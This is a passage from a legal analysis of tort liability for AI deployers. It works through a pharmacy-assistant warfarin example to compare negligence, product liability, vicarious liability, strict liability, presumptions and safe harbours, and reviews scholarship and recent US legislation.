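If the chain is liable as though the assistant were an employee, the answer itself is the breach, because a competent pharmacist would not have given it. The court then asks what would have happened if the answer had been correct, so the probability of causation stays at 52.5% and she wins. She also wins in strict product liability if jurors compare the assistant with one that performs as consumers expect. But if she has to identify a safer design, and that design gives the right answer nine times in ten, the probability falls to 47% and she loses.

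Strict liability for dangerous activities spares her from proving any mistake, yet it can be the hardest standard on causation. The activity itself is now the basis of liability, so a court would probably ask what would have happened without the assistant. On the figures from step one, only half the customers would then have asked a pharmacist:

0.5 × 0.7 × 75% = 26%

| Standard | What she must prove about causation | Who pays | How the chain could have avoided liability |
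|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Careful testing would probably have prevented the bleed (42%) | Neither company, on these figures | Test the assistant's drug advice and fix the errors |
| Strict product liability | A sound assistant would probably have prevented it (52.5%, or 47% with the safer design) | At 52.5%, the chain and the model company | Offer an assistant without the defect |
| Liability as for an employee | The right answer would probably have prevented it (52.5%) | The chain, which can seek contribution if the model company was also at fault | Match a competent pharmacist's answers, or refer drug questions to one |
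| Strict liability for dangerous activities | She would probably not have bled without the assistant (26%) | Neither company | Not offer the assistant |
| Negligence with a presumption of causation | Nothing at first, because the chain must disprove causation | The chain, unless it can prove the 80% figure | Test carefully, or keep records that rebut the presumption |
| Safe harbour | Irrelevant if the chain met the set standard; otherwise the same as negligence | The customer bears the loss | Meet the standard and keep proof of it |

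The chain can rebut the presumption by proving the 80% figure, because that would mean a 58% chance that she would have bled anyway. If it kept neither test results nor a copy of the version she used, the chain pays, because nobody can work out what careful testing would have caught.

### Is negligence enough?

*Negligence and AI's Human Users* (Selbst, 2020) explains why negligence may fail people injured by AI that advises a doctor, a driver or a financial adviser. Companies sell these tools for their ability to find patterns that people cannot, so the user often cannot tell an insight from an error. Negligence law does not hold people liable for harm that greater care would not have prevented. AI could therefore reduce injuries overall but leave the people it does injure with no one to sue, because the errors become "statistical certainties embedded within the technology".

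Selbst does not want product liability to take over, because professionals could then escape their duty of care "by buying a fancier computer". He believes negligence law may not adapt unless legislation at least requires AI to be interpretable and transparent.

His argument is strong for the pharmacist, who sees one alert and cannot know how often the assistant errs. It is weaker for a deployer like the chain, which can test the assistant before launch by asking it about every drug that interacts with warfarin and counting the wrong answers, even without understanding why it gets them wrong.

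Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, defends negligence as the main standard for developers of general-purpose models, partly because it takes better account of benefits to people other than the company. In the pharmacy example, suppose the assistant gives the right answer 99% of the time. Among 10,000 ordinary customers on warfarin, about 29 would bleed with the assistant and 39 or 40 without it. Preventing those ten or so bleeds is worth $10 million, but the chain earns nothing from that. The assistant's wrong answers cause 0.21 bleeds, and paying for exactly that harm would cost the chain $210,000, or $21 per customer. A chain that earned less than $21 per customer from the assistant might withdraw it, and more people would bleed.

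Ramakrishnan would make carelessness easier to prove. If a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety, the claimant could reach a jury without further evidence of breach. If this rule applied to deployers, the customer would not have to argue over whether the chain tested enough. She would still need to prove that better testing would have prevented the bleed.

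In *Reasonable AI*, Diamantis (2025) proposes that an AI system would be negligent if its injury rate exceeded the combined rate for all people and AI systems doing the same task. Suppose pharmacists give dangerous advice in four of every 10,000 answers and an AI assistant does so in two, and each handles half of the questions. The combined rate is three per 10,000, so the assistant would not be negligent, even when its answer was plainly wrong. The test encourages companies to adopt safer software, but anyone injured by that software would have no negligence claim.

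### The case for product liability

Sharkey argues that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. She cites *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a pedestrian alleged that Lyft's app had made a driver look away from the road to answer its queries. A Florida court let product liability apply because Lyft was in the best position to control that risk. The same reasoning applies to a chain that deploys an AI assistant, because the chain can change the assistant in an afternoon, while each customer would have to check every answer.

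Her other main argument is that lawsuits produce information. Some side effects of a drug appear only after millions of people have taken it, and the threat of liability gives manufacturers a reason to keep looking for them and to warn of what they find. New dangers from AI systems also emerge after release. Ramakrishnan fears that lawsuits could instead suppress information, because a developer's research into its own risks can become evidence against it. Both effects are plausible. Not knowing about a risk is a weak defence (step three), so a company gains little by not testing, but it may still prefer not to publish the results.

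Strict liability is also less strict in most courts than its name suggests. Sharkey acknowledges that most courts weigh a design's risks against its benefits and judge warnings by whether they were reasonable, much as they would in negligence. In a more recent article, *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey reject a single standard. They expect that treating all AI as a product, or all AI as a service, will usually be unworkable, and would choose the rule based on the use and the type of harm.

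Industry's main objection is that liability for harm caused by reckless users deters companies from adding safety features. In its brief supporting Tesla, the US Chamber of Commerce points out that the *Benavides* victims said the Model S needed geographic limits, a driver-facing camera and broader automatic braking because it had Autopilot, not that every car needed them. Tesla might therefore have reduced its exposure to liability by offering no driver assistance, a result the Chamber calls an "innovation tax". The Chamber adds that jurors may judge an older design by features that became standard later, as seat belts did within a decade of the three-point belt's invention in 1959.

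It would be a serious problem if adding a safety feature made a company worse off in court. The pharmacy chain's alerts, for example, are evidence that it foresaw wrong answers (step three), so courts should also count a working alert system in its favour. The argument is weaker for Autopilot, because the extra features were precautions against inattention, a danger that Autopilot may have increased.

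### AI as an agent without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, would hold the people and companies that use AI to objective standards of conduct, since AI programs have no intentions for a court to examine. Their most useful rule for deployers is that replacing a human agent with an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care. If a pharmacist on the chain's staff had carelessly told the customer that ibuprofen was safe, the chain would be liable as his employer. If the chain can avoid liability because software gave the answer, it has a legal incentive to replace the pharmacist.

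An employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, so the court must decide what counts as carelessness by a program. When Ayres and Balkin discuss false accusations, they compare a language model to a defectively designed product rather than a person, because it does not investigate facts as a journalist does. They ask whether its designers took reasonable care. That test is close to ordinary negligence, under which the pharmacy customer loses. Comparing a program with a person works better in a pharmacy, where the profession has a settled answer about warfarin and ibuprofen, than for a companion chatbot, which has no obvious human counterpart.

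Yao also starts from agency law but asks who controlled which part of the task. If a user sets a goal and the system chooses the means, Yao compares the system to an independent contractor, whose mistakes the client is not normally liable for. Liability then falls on the developer or deployer that gave the system its powers. If a person follows the system's advice, as the pharmacy customer did, liability depends on what the system disclosed. The company is more likely to be liable if the system presented its answer with false certainty. If the assistant had told the customer to check with a pharmacist and she had not, she would share the fault.

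Yao would require companies to build four things into an AI agent:

- confirmation from the user before high-risk actions
- disclosure of uncertainty and sources
- regular checks that the system is still pursuing the user's goal
- logs that nobody can secretly alter.

A judge can verify these features without understanding the model's statistics, which is the proposal's main attraction. But a system with all four can still give a wrong answer, and Yao accepts that users may click through confirmations out of habit. That habit also affects causation, because a claimant who blames a missing confirmation step must prove that she would have stopped if there had been one.

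### Dynamite and tigers

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, to blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. People who do these things must pay for the injuries they cause, however careful they were. A talk announced in Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) sets out the rest of his plan, which includes compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities and punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. The best argument for the plan is that ordinary damages come too late if a disaster bankrupts the company or kills the people who would have sued.

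Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities fits ordinary deployers poorly. Under section 20 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common use and creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care. Customer-service chatbots are common, and careful testing would remove much of the danger from an AI pharmacy assistant.

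Strict liability is also limited in scope. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened a farmer's mink into killing their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because the risk of frightening nervous animals is not what makes blasting exceptionally dangerous. Similarly, if a model is dangerous because it could help someone build a weapon, its developer could argue that a wrong answer about ibuprofen is outside that risk.

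The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, such as mass casualties from a bioweapon that AI helped to create. It would leave ordinary deployers under existing law.

### Presumptions and safe harbours

California has a precedent for presuming causation in a negligence case. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had neither a lifeguard nor the required warning sign, and nobody saw what happened. The California Supreme Court made the motel prove that its failure to provide a lifeguard had not caused the deaths, since a lifeguard would also have been a witness. A deployer that fails to log conversations is in a similar position, because logs help it catch errors and are also the best evidence of what went wrong.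 Yao would shift the burden of proof in such cases.

For the reasons in step two, a court should apply such a presumption only when the evidence is missing because of the deployer's own failure.

A safe harbour helps the deployer instead. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes it as immunity in exchange for measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. A 2018 Ohio law gives companies with a recognised cybersecurity programme a defence to tort claims over data breaches. Texas has had a comparable defence for AI since January 2026, but it applies only to enforcement by the attorney general, so it does not affect an injured person's tort claim.

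The best argument for a safe harbour is certainty, because a small pharmacy can follow a checklist more easily than it can predict what a jury will consider reasonable. The danger is that the checklist omits the test that mattered. If the audit never covered warfarin, the customer would recover nothing from the chain, even if she could prove causation. A fairer version would treat compliance as evidence of care that she could rebut.

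Immunity is also easier to defend if victims have another source of compensation, such as the no-fault schemes that Haykel calls the "net". These schemes still need a rule on causation. The US vaccine compensation programme presumes that a vaccine caused certain listed injuries if they appeared within a set time. A similar list for AI could easily include bleeding after wrong advice about warfarin, but an entry for depression after months of conversation would be much harder to write.

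### What legislators and the American Law Institute are doing

The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. A deployer could be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. The pharmacy chain's liability as a developer could therefore depend on whether writing a system's instructions counts as a substantial modification. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the bill would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could still adopt stronger protections. The bill does not appear to have become law as of early December 2026.

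California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, lets people sue companion chatbot operators that break its safety rules. They can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The law makes breach easier to prove, but the violation must still have caused the injury. It would not help the pharmacy customer, because it excludes chatbots that businesses use only for customer service.

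In December 2025 President Trump directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot by itself override state tort law, and Congress does not appear to have done so.

The American Law Institute has been working on its own answer since October 2024. Its *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* describes a project to draw principles for AI from existing tort doctrine. Mark Geistfeld of New York University leads the drafting as reporter, and Ramakrishnan is also on the project. The project focuses on bodily injury and property damage, according to Pharmaceutical Executive (2025), so it may help less with purely emotional harm. The institute scheduled a meeting of advisers and members for 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft, according to its *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The finished principles will not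 bind courts, but judges often follow the institute's work.

### Matching the standard to the deployer's control

Ayres and Balkin note that one company may train a model, another fine-tune it and a third offer it to users, and that each company's duty should depend on its role. The same approach works for deployers, because they differ widely in how much they can do to prevent errors.

If the chain only resells access to the model company's health assistant, under that company's name, and cannot change how it works, negligence is the best standard. The chain should choose its supplier carefully, pass on warnings and act on complaints. Strict liability would make it pay for errors it could neither find nor fix, although a large chain could put pressure on its supplier, which was one of the court's reasons for strict liability in *Bolger*. Many states protect retailers that did not make or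 alter a defective product, often with an exception if the manufacturer is insolvent or cannot be sued. That exception should also apply to AI, since the chain, not the customer, chose the supplier.

In the original example, the chain writes the assistant's instructions and lets it answer questions that customers used to ask a pharmacist. The chain should be liable as if a pharmacist on its staff had given the answer. The customer would then not have to show what better testing would have caught, and the chain could reduce its risk by having the assistant refer all questions about blood thinners to a person. Courts would have to extend the law to adopt this rule. The rule also assumes a settled standard for how a human should do the job, so negligence in design and monitoring is more workable for a companion chatbot. The chatbot's company should bear the burden of proof if it failed to keep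 proper logs.

This recommendation also assumes that the chain would keep offering a good assistant at a cost of about $21 per customer. If that cost drove useful assistants off the market, negligence or a safe harbour combined with no-fault compensation would be better.

If the chain retrains the model on its own data, it should be liable as a manufacturer. The retrained model is custom-made for the chain, but all the chain's customers receive the same assistant, so with respect to them it should count as mass-market under Sharkey's distinction between mass-market and custom software.

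The model company should remain liable for defects that were already in its model, so experts may need to find out which company introduced the error. They can put the customer's question to both versions many times. If the original is wrong 5% of the time and the retrained version 40%, the share of the retrained version's errors that are extra is:

(40 − 5) / 40 = 87.5%

On those figures, the retraining probably caused the wrong answer. If both versions were instead wrong 40% of the time, the error would probably have come from the original model. The chain would then still be liable to the customer for selling a defective product, but it would have a strong contribution claim against the model company.
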